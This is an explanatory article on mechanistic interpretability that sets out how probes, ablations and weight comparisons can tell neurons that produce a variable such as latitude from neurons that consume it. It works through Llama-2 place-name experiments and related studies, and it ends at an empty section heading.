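# Telling producer neurons from consumer neurons by ablation and retrained probes

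## How neurons read and write, and what a probe measures

Probing and ablation are two standard methods of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some quantity, such as the latitude of a named place, from the numbers inside a larger network. It measures how well that quantity can be extracted from the network's internal state. Researchers ablate a part of the network by overwriting its output and letting everything after it run as usual, to measure what difference the part makes. Used together on a single neuron, the two methods can help establish whether the neuron supplies a piece of information to later layers or depends on information from earlier layers.

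These networks are transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, it computes a probability for every token that could come next.

### The residual stream

At every token position a transformer maintains a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers: 4,096 of them in the smallest model of Meta's Llama-2 family and 8,192 in the largest. The vector starts out as an embedding, which depends on the token alone. Each layer then makes two additions to it. The first comes from an attention block, which brings in information from other positions. The second comes from an MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron"), which works on each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the *residual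 stream*. Written out, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, do, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and the other terms are whatever the attention and MLP blocks of each layer added. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling that each block applies to its input. For a fixed input that step comes close to a linear map with one overall scale factor, so the picture of a sum survives.

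Because the blocks only add to the stream, information stays there until a later block cancels it by adding its negative. A variable found at layer 40 may therefore have entered at layer 10. Elhage and colleagues point out that one MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about a hundred times as many neurons as dimensions have already contributed. Since a variable can't be assumed to have its own coordinate, researchers look for a *direction* in the stream, a weighted combination of all its coordinates, along which the variable increases.

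### One neuron

An MLP block is a collection of neurons that work side by side. Each has a vector of input weights $w_{\text{in}}$ and a vector of output weights $w_{\text{out}}$, both as long as the stream itself. In the notation of Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, slightly adapted, a neuron that receives the normalised stream $z$ has the activation

$$a = \phi(w_{\text{in}} \cdot z)$$

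and adds the vector $a\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the stream. The function $\phi$ is nonlinear. The simplest choice, ReLU, leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero.

In a toy stream with three coordinates, $z = (2, -1, 0.5)$, and no normalisation, a neuron with input weights $(1, 0, 2)$ computes the dot product $2 + 0 + 1 = 3$, which ReLU leaves unchanged. If its output weights are $(0, 0.5, 0)$, it adds $(0, 1.5, 0)$, and the stream becomes $(2, 0.5, 0.5)$. In the field's shorthand, this neuron *reads* from the first and third coordinates and *writes* to the second. These terms refer only to the dot product and the addition. The activation doesn't depend on the output weights, so recording activations alone can show what activates the neuron but not where it writes.

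Most recent models use a slightly more complicated unit. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe *gated* neurons, which have two input vectors, a gate vector and a linear input vector. The common variant SwiGLU, which the Llama and OLMo models use, computes

$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot z)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot z)$$

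where Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. The product can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so the same neuron adds its output vector in some contexts and subtracts it in others. For a gated neuron there is also no single direction that it reads. An activation that follows latitude may owe this to the gate, to the linear input or to both.

### Linear probes

The example that recurs in what follows comes from Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They ran the names of 39,585 places around the world through Llama-2 models and saved the residual stream at the last token of each name, once per layer. For each layer this gives a matrix $A$ with one row per place. A second matrix $Y$ holds the true latitudes and longitudes. A *linear probe* is a matrix of weights $W$ that turns the first into an estimate of the second, $\hat{Y} = AW$. Gurnee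 and Tegmark fitted it by ridge regression:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda\|W\|_2^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y$$

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of free parameters can otherwise fit chance patterns in its training set. Cross-validation on the training places determines the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$.

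The score comes from places that the probe did not see in training. The usual measure is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than guessing the average $\bar{y}$ every time. At 60% of the way through the largest Llama-2 model, Gurnee and Tegmark measured an $R^2$ of 0.911 for places worldwide, so the probe's squared error was about 9% of the total variance. For schools, bridges and other sites in New York City, most of them obscure, the same model reached only 0.359.

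Fitting a separate probe at every layer and plotting $R^2$ against depth gives the *probe curve*. For both places and dates, the curve rises smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levels off. Each point measures the whole running sum up to that layer, so the flat part is ambiguous. The later layers may add nothing about latitude, or they may keep adding to what is there without making latitude any easier for a linear probe to predict.

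A high $R^2$ on held-out places shows that the variable is *linearly decodable*, meaning that places line up roughly from south to north along some direction in the stream. A more flexible probe would not have found much more. When Gurnee and Tegmark replaced the linear probe with a small neural network of 256 hidden neurons, the worldwide score in the largest model rose from 0.911 to 0.926, and the New York score fell. This need not hold for other variables. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis (2026)* warns that a linear probe can miss information encoded nonlinearly, so a low score is weak evidence that the variable is absent.

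Even a high score doesn't settle what the model represents. Suppose the stream didn't encode latitude, only a separate direction for each country ("is in Norway", "is in Kenya"). A probe could give each direction a weight equal to the country's latitude and place every town at the centre of its country. The map would look reasonable, but the latitudes would come entirely from the probe. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this objection and tested it by training probes with one country left out at a time. For each place, they measured the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was missing from the training data. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right direction relative to the others but at the wrong coordinates. This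 is only weak evidence against a pure country list, since the model could hold a hierarchy of regions that cuts across borders.

A probe might also learn the task on its own from whatever input it gets. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common control for this, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on randomised labels and compare the scores.

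None of these checks shows whether the model *uses* the variable. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes the information an observer could decode from the information later computations use, and the two can differ greatly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes in an image. In the final layers, a linear probe on the vector of a single patch containing a shape recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that vector with the corresponding one from an image with a different count did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but the same replacement could change the answer from 1 to 2.

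Part of this follows from the architecture. A standard vision transformer takes its answer from one summary token, so after the last attention block the patch tokens can't affect the output, however much a probe can extract from them. The experiment used a single small model and artificial images, and Huang and Chang call their account of the mechanism preliminary, but the result still shows that a probe can score well on information the model doesn't use. A language model's stream could likewise contain latitude as a by-product that no later block uses.

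### Ablation and next-token loss

To find out what a neuron contributes, we have to intervene on it. *Ablating* a neuron means replacing its activation $a$ with another value $\tilde{a}$ and running the rest of the model as usual. This changes the stream at that layer by $(\tilde{a} - a)\,w_{\text{out}}$, and every later block computes from the altered stream. In the toy example, setting the activation to zero removes the $(0, 1.5, 0)$ that the neuron had added and changes nothing else at that layer.

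The replacement is usually one of three values. Zero ablation uses zero, which is the simplest choice and, according to *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads (2024)*, the most common. Mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over a set of inputs. Resample ablation uses the neuron's activation on a different input.

The choice affects what the experiment removes. Imagine a neuron whose activation runs from 4 for the southernmost places to 6 for the northernmost, with an average of 5. Later layers were trained with roughly $5\,w_{\text{out}}$ always present in the stream at place names. Setting the activation to zero deletes that constant along with the variation, so any harm to the model may come from the missing constant and have nothing to do with latitude. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us? (2026)* makes the general point that zero is an arbitrary value for the model,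 not a neutral one. Setting the activation to 5 keeps the constant and deletes only the variation. Resampling might insert 5.8, the value for Oslo, into a sentence about Nairobi. The neuron does produce that value, but it corresponds to the wrong latitude here, so resampling may harm the model by adding false information as well as by removing the correct information.

Mean ablation requires choosing which inputs to average over. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust (2024)* explains, mean and resample ablation remove only what varies across the chosen inputs. Averaging over place names therefore leaves intact whatever the neuron contributes to marking the token as a place, while averaging over ordinary text would remove some of that too. Researchers also differ in how they compute the mean. *Optimal ablation for interpretability (2024)*, for example, computes a separate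 mean for each token position, from 20,000 samples. The mean can also be an untypical value for a neuron that is nearly inactive on most inputs and very active on a few.

The *next-token loss* is used to measure harm to the model as a whole. At the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a matrix that yields one score per token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss at a position is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Because the logarithm is natural, the unit is the *nat*. If the model gave the right token a probability of 1, the loss would be 0.

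Suppose the intact model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80 after "The Eiffel Tower stands in". The loss on that token is $-\ln 0.80 \approx 0.22$ nats. Ablating one neuron lowers the probability to 0.60 and raises the loss to 0.51 nats, an increase of 0.29. Reported losses are averages over many tokens. If this token is one of 1,000 and the other 999 keep their probabilities, the average rises by only 0.0003 nats.

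Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons in Llama-2 that follow location or date by searching for neurons whose input *or* output weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's. Suppose one of these neurons is in a late layer, where the probe curve is already flat, and its activation rises with the latitude of the place in the text. Since the activation is a function of the stream, something related to latitude must already have been in the stream. That could have been latitude itself or only information that helps determine it, such as the identity of the country. The activation alone therefore doesn't show whether the neuron helped put latitude into the stream or read latitude that was already there.

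## What makes a neuron a producer or a consumer

Whether a neuron supplies latitude or uses it depends on what would change if the neuron or its input were different, so both roles have to be defined counterfactually.

### Two definitions

A *producer* of latitude is a neuron whose output makes latitude easier to decode from later layers. To make this exact, choose a layer $m$ and a class of probes, for example all linear ones. Let $D_m$ be the highest held-out $R^2$ that a probe of this class reaches on the stream after layer $m$. Then ablate neuron $n$, train new probes on the altered activations, and let $D_m^{-n}$ be the highest score they reach. The neuron is a producer of latitude at layer $m$ if

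$$D_m - D_m^{-n} > 0$$

by more than the chance variation between one fitted probe and the next. The definition works equally well for a group of neurons that we ablate together.

A *consumer* of latitude must meet two conditions. Its activation must depend on latitude already in its input, so that shifting the incoming stream along the latitude direction, with everything else fixed, changes the activation. Its output must also affect something other than latitude, so that ablating the neuron changes another variable in the stream or the next-token probabilities.

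"Producer" and "consumer" are descriptive labels, not established terms. In *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, Kearney (2023) uses the related terms "read" direction and "write" direction for each neuron, and looks for pairs in which an earlier neuron writes along a direction that a later one reads.

A variable can be present in the stream and have very little effect until something reads it. Oskin wrote a direction into the stream at layer 8, with and without a unit at layer 10 that reads the direction and promotes an unrelated token. The written direction alone promoted the token by a factor of 1.1 and the reading unit alone had no effect, but together they promoted it by a factor of 3.5.

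Whether a neuron is a producer or a consumer depends on the variable. A neuron that reads latitude and marks the place as European is a consumer of latitude and a producer of the variable "continent". The classification also depends on the class of probes, because the name of a place already determines its latitude. If the class included a probe with a table of all places and their coordinates, that probe could decode latitude from any activations that identify the place, and no neuron could improve on that. More generally, by the data processing inequality, no computation on a text can increase the information that the text contains about latitude. A producer instead makes that information accessible to a simple probe.

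### Four neurons that follow latitude

Consider four imaginary neurons whose activations all rise with the latitude of the place in the text.

| Neuron | What it reads | What it writes | Effect of ablating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name neuron | Features of the name and its context | Latitude | Latitude becomes harder to decode |
| Europe neuron | Latitude | A higher logit (the score before softmax) for "Europe" | "Europe" becomes less likely, and latitude stays decodable |
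| Amplifier | Latitude | More of the same latitude signal | Latitude becomes harder to decode, but perhaps only many layers later |
| Climate neuron | How cold the place is | A higher logit for "snow" | "Snow" becomes less likely, and latitude usually stays decodable |

Suppose the activations of the name neuron, the Europe neuron and the amplifier all equal latitude divided by ten: 6.0 for Oslo, 4.2 for Rome and −3.4 for Sydney. All three then have the same correlation with latitude, however many places we test, because a correlation coefficient depends only on the pairs of activation and latitude. The neurons differ in how their activations are computed and in where their output vectors point, but the correlation doesn't measure either.

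The climate neuron is easier to identify. Places get colder away from the equator in both directions, so its activation rises with latitude only when the places are mostly northern. On Ushuaia, at 55° south, it would be highly active and a true latitude neuron would not. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) uses a similar check for neurons that follow numbers. It presents each number both as a digit string ("17") and as a word ("seventeen"), then compares a neuron's responses to the two formats to tell whether it follows the number itself or the digit tokens.

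Even a neuron that encodes coldness can count as a producer of latitude. If latitude is still poorly decodable where the neuron writes, a probe can use coldness to guess latitude, and ablating the neuron will lower the probe's score. The definition depends only on how well latitude can be decoded, so it can't exclude a variable that is merely correlated with latitude.

Linear correlation also misses neurons with a bell-shaped response, which peaks at some middle value. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* selected 30 neurons per model by linear correlation with the number and found none with this response. When it selected 30 by quadratic fit instead, up to 43% had it. A neuron that is active only for places near the tropics could likewise help produce latitude but never appear in a search for neurons whose activation rises with latitude.

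A large activation doesn't show that a neuron is a producer, because neurons in the same block can cancel one another. If one neuron adds $(0, 1.5, 0)$ to the stream and another adds $(0, -1.5, 0)$ for the same places, both are strongly active but their outputs sum to zero. *RACE* (2026), a method for measuring how consistently neurons contribute to a block's output, therefore projects each neuron's output onto its block's total update.

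The definition has to specify a layer because the amplifier can be a producer at one layer but not at an earlier one. Suppose one coordinate of the stream contains latitude with a variance of 1 plus noise with a variance of 0.1. The best linear probe on this coordinate has an $R^2$ of $1/1.1 \approx 0.91$. The amplifier doubles both the latitude and the noise, so a new probe halves its weight and still scores 0.91. Ablating the amplifier would therefore have no effect on the score directly after it. Now suppose later blocks add unrelated content with a variance of 1 to the same coordinate. At this later layer, the score is $4/(4.4 + 1) \approx 0.74$ with the amplifier and $1/2.1 \approx 0.48$ without it, so the amplifier is a producer there.

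A neuron can be both a producer and a consumer of latitude. If it depends on latitude in its input, and its output vector points partly along the latitude direction and partly towards "Europe", it meets both definitions. A test that sorts neurons into two bins would misdescribe such a neuron, so the two roles need separate scores.

### What the order of layers rules out

We can tell without an experiment that a neuron in a layer after $m$ can't influence the stream as it stands right after layer $m$, because that stream has already been computed when the neuron runs. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the corresponding rule for positions: an attention head can read only from the current token and those before it. Within one forward pass (a single run through all the layers), influence therefore moves only to later layers and to the same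 or later tokens.

Suppose that in an 80-layer model the probe curve is flat from layer 48 onwards, and the activation of a neuron in layer 60 correlates with latitude. Ablating this neuron doesn't change any activation at layer 48, so $D_{48}$ can't change. The neuron therefore did not produce the latitude information that the probe decodes at layer 48.

The neuron could still be a producer at layer 70. It might amplify the latitude signal before other blocks add interference, or write latitude along a new direction after an intervening block has removed it from the old one. Latitude can reach layer 70 without either, since it stays in the stream unless a later block cancels it. The simplest guess is that most of the latitude information at layer 70 was already present at layer 48, but the order of layers no longer settles whether the neuron is a producer, so an ablation is needed to find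 out.

The argument holds only within one forward pass. When a model generates text, a late neuron can affect which token comes next, and that token is then fed to the first layer in the next pass. This loop doesn't arise in Gurnee and Tegmark's experiments on place names, because the model only reads names that the researchers supply.

The argument also depends on the class of probes. Latitude may be present at layer 10 in a form that a linear probe can't use, and neurons in layer 30 may convert it into a form that it can. These neurons are producers for linear probes, but they may add nothing for probes flexible enough to read the earlier form.

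### Probe directions and output directions

A neuron's weights offer further evidence without any ablation. The usual way to compare them with the probe's weight vector is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. A neuron whose input weights resemble the probe's vector may be a consumer of latitude, and one whose output weights resemble it may be a producer, but neither resemblance is conclusive.

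A neuron's input vector is itself a linear probe, because $w_{\text{in}} \cdot z$ is a weighted sum of the stream's coordinates. If this sum has a correlation of 0.9 with latitude, the best linear probe at the same point must have an $R^2$ of at least $0.9^2 = 0.81$, so latitude was already linearly decodable before the neuron acted. The neuron can make latitude more decodable in the next layer only through its nonlinearity, because a linear probe could already compute any weighted sum of the coordinates.

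A nonlinearity can combine a name with its context in ways that a sum cannot. The Chilean capital, Santiago, is at 33° south and Santiago de Compostela, in Spain, is at 43° north, so a mention of Spain in the context should shift the latitude estimate for "Santiago" by 76 degrees. The same mention should not shift the estimate for "Madrid". Adding one contribution from the name and one from the context cannot produce both results, but the product in a gated neuron can. The neuron's activation may therefore follow latitude even if neither of its two factors does, so each factor needs its own check.

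The output side has a different problem, which researchers who analyse brain recordings described long before it came up in language models. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish two kinds of direction. A *filter* is the set of weights a decoder uses to extract a signal from the measurements. A *pattern* is the direction in which the measurements change when the signal changes.

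Their simplest example has two coordinates,

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

where $s$ is the signal and $d$ an unrelated disturbance, such as a heartbeat in a brain recording. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives $s$ exactly, so the best filter is $(1, -1)$. The signal itself is present only in the first coordinate, so the pattern is $(1, 0)$. The decoder uses the second coordinate purely to remove the disturbance.

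Now let $s$ be latitude and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two coordinates of the residual stream. A neuron that adds latitude to the first coordinate has the output direction $(1, 0)$, which has a cosine of 0.71 with the probe. The output direction $(0, -1)$ has the same cosine, although the second coordinate contains no latitude. A neuron with input weights $(0, -1)$ also has a cosine of 0.71 with the probe, but it responds only to the disturbance. To read latitude without the disturbance, a neuron needs the same weights as the probe, $(1, -1)$. Comparing input weights with the filter and output weights with the pattern therefore makes more sense.

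The gap between filter and pattern is wider in a second example from Haufe and colleagues, which separates two classes. The pattern is again $(1, 0)$, but the best filter is proportional to $(1, 2)$, so the coordinate without any signal gets twice the weight of the coordinate that has it. The cosine between them is 0.45.

Haufe and colleagues also prove a formula that turns a filter into its pattern. For a single variable it is

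$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\sigma_{\hat{s}}^2}$$

where $w$ is the filter, $\Sigma_x$ the covariance matrix of the measurements and $\sigma_{\hat{s}}^2$ the variance of the decoder's output. In the two-coordinate example, if $s$ and $d$ both have a variance of 1,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is the pattern. Filter and pattern are sure to be parallel only if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variances. For a probe fitted by ordinary least squares there is a shortcut, since the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each coordinate with the variable. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) calls a model fitted in this direction, from the variable to the activations, an *encoding probe*.

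If the variable has only two values, the difference between the two average activations gives the pattern. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured how far the weights of linear probes differ from this pattern in two language models. Their variable was whether an internal state from a written-out chain of reasoning leads to the correct answer when transplanted into a run that has to answer at once. Over 25 tasks and three layers, the median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern and the difference of averages nearly coincided, with a cosine of 0.99.

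If latitude behaves similarly, a neuron that writes exactly along latitude's pattern will have a cosine of about 0.3 with the probe. Two random vectors in a 4,096-dimensional stream typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a ranking by cosine could still place the neuron near the top, but a cutoff at 0.5 would discard it. The probe weights also varied with the training questions. Mehrafarin and Konstas fitted each probe five times on different subsets, and the least similar pair had a median cosine of 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the patterns.

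The two-coordinate example can also include a producer that no search by correlation would find. Suppose the second coordinate starts out empty, so a probe can read only $s + d$ and reaches an $R^2$ of 0.5. If a neuron then computes $d$ in a way that no linear probe could and writes it into the second coordinate, the score rises to 1. Ablating the neuron returns the score to 0.5, so the neuron is a producer of latitude, even though its activation is uncorrelated with latitude and its output vector is perpendicular to latitude's pattern.

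Output weights are more informative when combined with activations. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) examines neurons that might determine which of two documents a model's answer follows. It multiplies each neuron's activation by the dot product of the neuron's output vector and the direction for this choice, then sums the results. On 592 held-out cases, the sum separated the two kinds of answer with an AUROC of 0.934. (AUROC is the probability that a random case of one kind scores higher than a random case of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.) Random sets of neurons from the same layers averaged 0.536, though 2 of the 100 sets did as well as the selected neurons.

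This is good evidence that the selected neurons write along the direction, but it doesn't meet the counterfactual definition, because the same information could reach later layers from elsewhere. If the direction is a probe's weight vector, the product equals the neuron's direct contribution to that probe's prediction, but a new probe might predict accurately without it.

### Comparing a neuron's input with its output

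An amplifier should be recognisable from its own weights. For a neuron with a ReLU and a positive activation $a = w_{\text{in}} \cdot z$, the stream's value along the input weights after the neuron has written is

$$w_{\text{in}} \cdot (z + a\,w_{\text{out}}) = a\,(1 + w_{\text{in}} \cdot w_{\text{out}})$$

if we ignore normalisation. When $w_{\text{in}} \cdot w_{\text{out}}$ is 0.5, the neuron makes what it reads half as strong again. When it is −1, the neuron erases it.

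Kearney found neurons of both kinds in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-J, two older models without gates, and called them "preserve" and "erase" neurons. In most layers, write directions best matched read directions in the same layer, often those of the same neuron. Kearney had expected them to match the read directions of the next few layers. Kearney then removed a few of these neurons from layer 1 of GPT-2 and compared the MLP block's input and output along each neuron's read direction. The correlation between input and output vanished or reversed when a preserve neuron was removed, and rose substantially when an erase neuron was. Kearney hypothesizes that preserve neurons protect a feature against interference from other writes, much as the amplifier does in the arithmetic above. The sample was small, and Kearney did not establish which variables the directions represented.

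Gerstner and Schütze extended the comparison to gated neurons, classifying all the MLP neurons in 12 models, including Llama-2-7B, by two cosines, that of the output vector with the linear input vector and that of the output vector with the gate vector. A cosine counts as clearly different from zero if its size exceeds 0.5. Reversing both the linear input and output vectors flips the sign of the gate's cosine without changing the neuron's behaviour, so the classification ignores that sign, which leaves six classes.

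| Linear input and output | Gate aligned with output | Gate not aligned with output |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Opposite directions | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Roughly perpendicular | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

A conditional enrichment neuron strengthens what its linear input detects, but only when its gate detects a separate condition. If the neuron strengthens latitude, the condition might be that the token belongs to a place name. A proportional change neuron writes along its gate direction, by an amount that depends on the linear input and can be negative. An orthogonal output neuron writes along a direction that neither of its input vectors detects.

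In Llama-3.2-3B, the model that Gerstner and Schütze report in most detail, a quarter of all neurons write along a direction that they also read. The share reaches half in layers 7 to 11 of the 28. More than 80% of these neurons belong to the conditional enrichment class. Fewer neurons in the late layers read and write the same direction, and those that do tend to be depletion or proportional change neurons. The median cosine between linear input and output is positive in the early layers of all 12 models and negative at the end. The trend may be specific to gated models, since depletion neurons in GPT-2 mostly appear early.

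These figures make amplification less likely for a late neuron that follows latitude than for a neuron in layer 10. But they are averages over all neurons, and the few that follow latitude may be exceptions. The classes also don't separate producers from consumers. A name neuron, which turns features of a name into latitude, and a Europe neuron, which turns latitude into a prediction of "Europe", both write along a direction they don't read, so both are orthogonal output neurons. The classification only compares a neuron's input and output directions with each other, and telling a producer from a consumer requires knowing which of them is related to latitude.

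A neuron's cosine can also be misleading when its filter and pattern differ. A neuron that reads latitude through the filter $(1, 2)$ and writes it back along the pattern $(1, 0)$ is an amplifier, but its cosine of 0.45 places it among the orthogonal output neurons. Gerstner and Schütze observed that the cosines of enrichment neurons stay clearly below 1, and they take this to mean that the neurons add related information, for example "Dublin" where the input contains "Ireland". Neurons that read a feature through a filter and write it back along a different pattern would also have cosines clearly below 1, without adding anything new. Gerstner and Schütze present their account of what the classes do as a hypothesis and leave the ablation experiments that could test it to future work.

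## Necessary or sufficient, and for what

A neuron's weights can suggest what it does, but researchers usually want to make the stronger claim that it is necessary or sufficient for a variable such as latitude. That claim is incomplete until we specify whether the neuron is necessary or sufficient for decoding latitude at a given layer, which concerns what a probe can extract there, or for the model's behaviour, meaning its next-token probabilities on some set of prompts. Necessity and sufficiency for each of these make four possible claims, which apply to single neurons and to groups, and each needs its own test.

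| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| Necessary for decoding | Ablate the neurons, train a new probe at a later layer and see whether its score falls |
| Necessary for behaviour | Ablate the neurons and see whether the model's answers get worse |
| Sufficient for decoding | Train a probe on the activations of these neurons alone |
| Sufficient for behaviour | Activate the neurons where they would normally be inactive, or ablate all the others, and see whether the model gives the answer |

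The name neuron turns features of a name into latitude, and the Europe neuron reads latitude and promotes "Europe". Suppose the name neuron is the model's only source of latitude. Both activations follow latitude exactly, so a probe can decode it perfectly from either one. Ablating either neuron makes "Europe" less likely after "Oslo is in", because without the name neuron the Europe neuron has no latitude to read. Activating either one strongly on a made-up place name makes "Europe" more likely. Three of the four tests therefore give the same result for a producer and a consumer. Only the test of necessity for decoding separates them, because a new probe fails without the name neuron but succeeds without the Europe neuron.

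The two versions of the test for behavioural sufficiency can also give different results. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by promoting "Prize". If we run the model on random words and give this neuron the activation it had on "Nobel Peace", the model predicts "Prize" again, because that activation already reflects the head's work. But if we keep the original text and ablate everything except the neuron, we remove the head and the neuron loses the input it needs. A late neuron can thus pass the activation test even if it depends entirely on earlier components.

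### Decoding from a few neurons

Sufficiency for decoding is the easiest claim to test because it requires only recorded activations, but it is weak evidence about a neuron's role. Work on image networks had shown a similar gap before anyone applied these methods to large language models. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, review experiments that compared how selectively a unit responds to one class of image with how much accuracy the network loses without it, and found little relation between the two. When researchers measured the worst-affected class instead of overall accuracy, they found a weak correlation, with a magnitude of about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant.

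*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) made the search for such neurons in language models systematic with *sparse probing*. A sparse probe is a linear classifier that gives nonzero weight to at most $k$ neurons in a layer. With $k = 1$ it picks out a single neuron, and increasing $k$ shows how many neurons it takes to decode a feature well. Choosing the neurons is difficult because a layer of 4,096 contains about 11 billion sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between texts with and without the feature. They then either discarded neurons in stages, retraining the probe each time, or, for small $k$, ran an algorithm that provably finds the best set among those left.

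"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" searched for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Single neurons in the middle layers identified French text or code in the programming language Go. In early layers, features were more often spread over several neurons. The summed activations of three neurons that each responded to many unrelated phrases could single out "social security" almost perfectly.

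These results depend on the examples used for comparison. One neuron recognised the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). But paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were on section titles. A random sample of other text contains few section titles, so these false alarms barely lowered the score.

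Even with well-chosen examples, a sparse probe may rank consumers above producers. Suppose ten producers each write latitude plus independent noise along the same direction, and the noise has the same variance as latitude. A probe on any one of them has an $R^2$ of $1/(1+1) = 0.5$. When the ten contributions add up in the residual stream, the noise has only a tenth of the signal's variance, so a probe on a consumer that reads this total has an $R^2$ of $1/1.1 \approx 0.91$. A search for the single best neuron across all layers would select the consumer, even though the model represents latitude only because of the ten producers.

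Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that probing offers limited insight into causation, and ablated some of the neurons they found. Setting the French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons. Ablating one such neuron in the largest model, which has about 524,000, raised the loss by only 0.2%. A neuron can therefore be a good detector of French and still be almost unnecessary for predicting French text.

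Later work comes closer to testing the claims directly. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tests whether groups of neurons are necessary for the model's behaviour and whether they are sufficient for it.

### Encoded information and used information

Two years before sparse probing, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) showed in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* that the best neurons for a probe can differ from those that affect the model's output. They studied grammatical attributes such as tense and gender in multilingual BERT and XLM-R, two models trained to fill in missing words. Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of a layer's output vector, not the hidden units of an MLP block, but the four claims apply to coordinates in the same way.

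They compared three ways of ranking the coordinates. The first used the weights of a linear probe. The second added coordinates one at a time according to how much they improved a probe that assumes normally distributed activations. The third used no probe and ranked coordinates by how much their averages differed between, say, masculine and feminine words.

Researchers usually evaluated a ranking by giving its top $k$ coordinates to the probe that had produced it. The result therefore depended on the quality of both the ranking and the probe. For some attributes, one probe did better with random or even deliberately bad coordinates than another did with its own top-ranked coordinates. The exact search in sparse probing was partly a response to this problem.

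Antverg and Belinkov then set coordinates to zero and looked at the words the model predicted. In most cases, the output stayed the same with about 400 of the 768 coordinates zeroed at layer 2, or 200 to 300 at layers 7 and 12. With 600 to 700 zeroed, the model mostly predicted meaningless punctuation.

They also tried what they call *translation*, which shifts each chosen coordinate from its average for one value of the attribute towards its average for another. For Spanish gender at layer 2, they applied both interventions to the 50 coordinates with the largest differences in averages:

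| Intervention on 50 coordinates | Wrong word predicted | Same word, different gender |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 1% | 0% |
| Translation | 49% | 37% |

Zeroing tests whether the coordinates are necessary for behaviour, and these 50 were not, presumably because the other 718 still carried enough information about gender. Translation is closer to a test of sufficiency for behaviour, because it adds evidence for the wrong gender that can outweigh what the other coordinates contain. But the shift was up to eight times the difference between the averages, so the result is better evidence that the model can respond to these coordinates than that it normally relies on them. The task was also unusual, because the original word was visible in the input and the model only had to reproduce it.

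The ranking that assumed normal distributions chose the best small sets of coordinates for decoding, but it was the worst of the three for changing Spanish gender at layer 2. It reached 25% with 80 coordinates, while the ranking by averages reached 37% with 50. This is good evidence that coordinates can be sufficient for decoding without being the ones that most influence behaviour. Antverg and Belinkov did not train new probes on the altered layers, so their results don't show which coordinates are necessary for decoding.

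### Neurons for single entities

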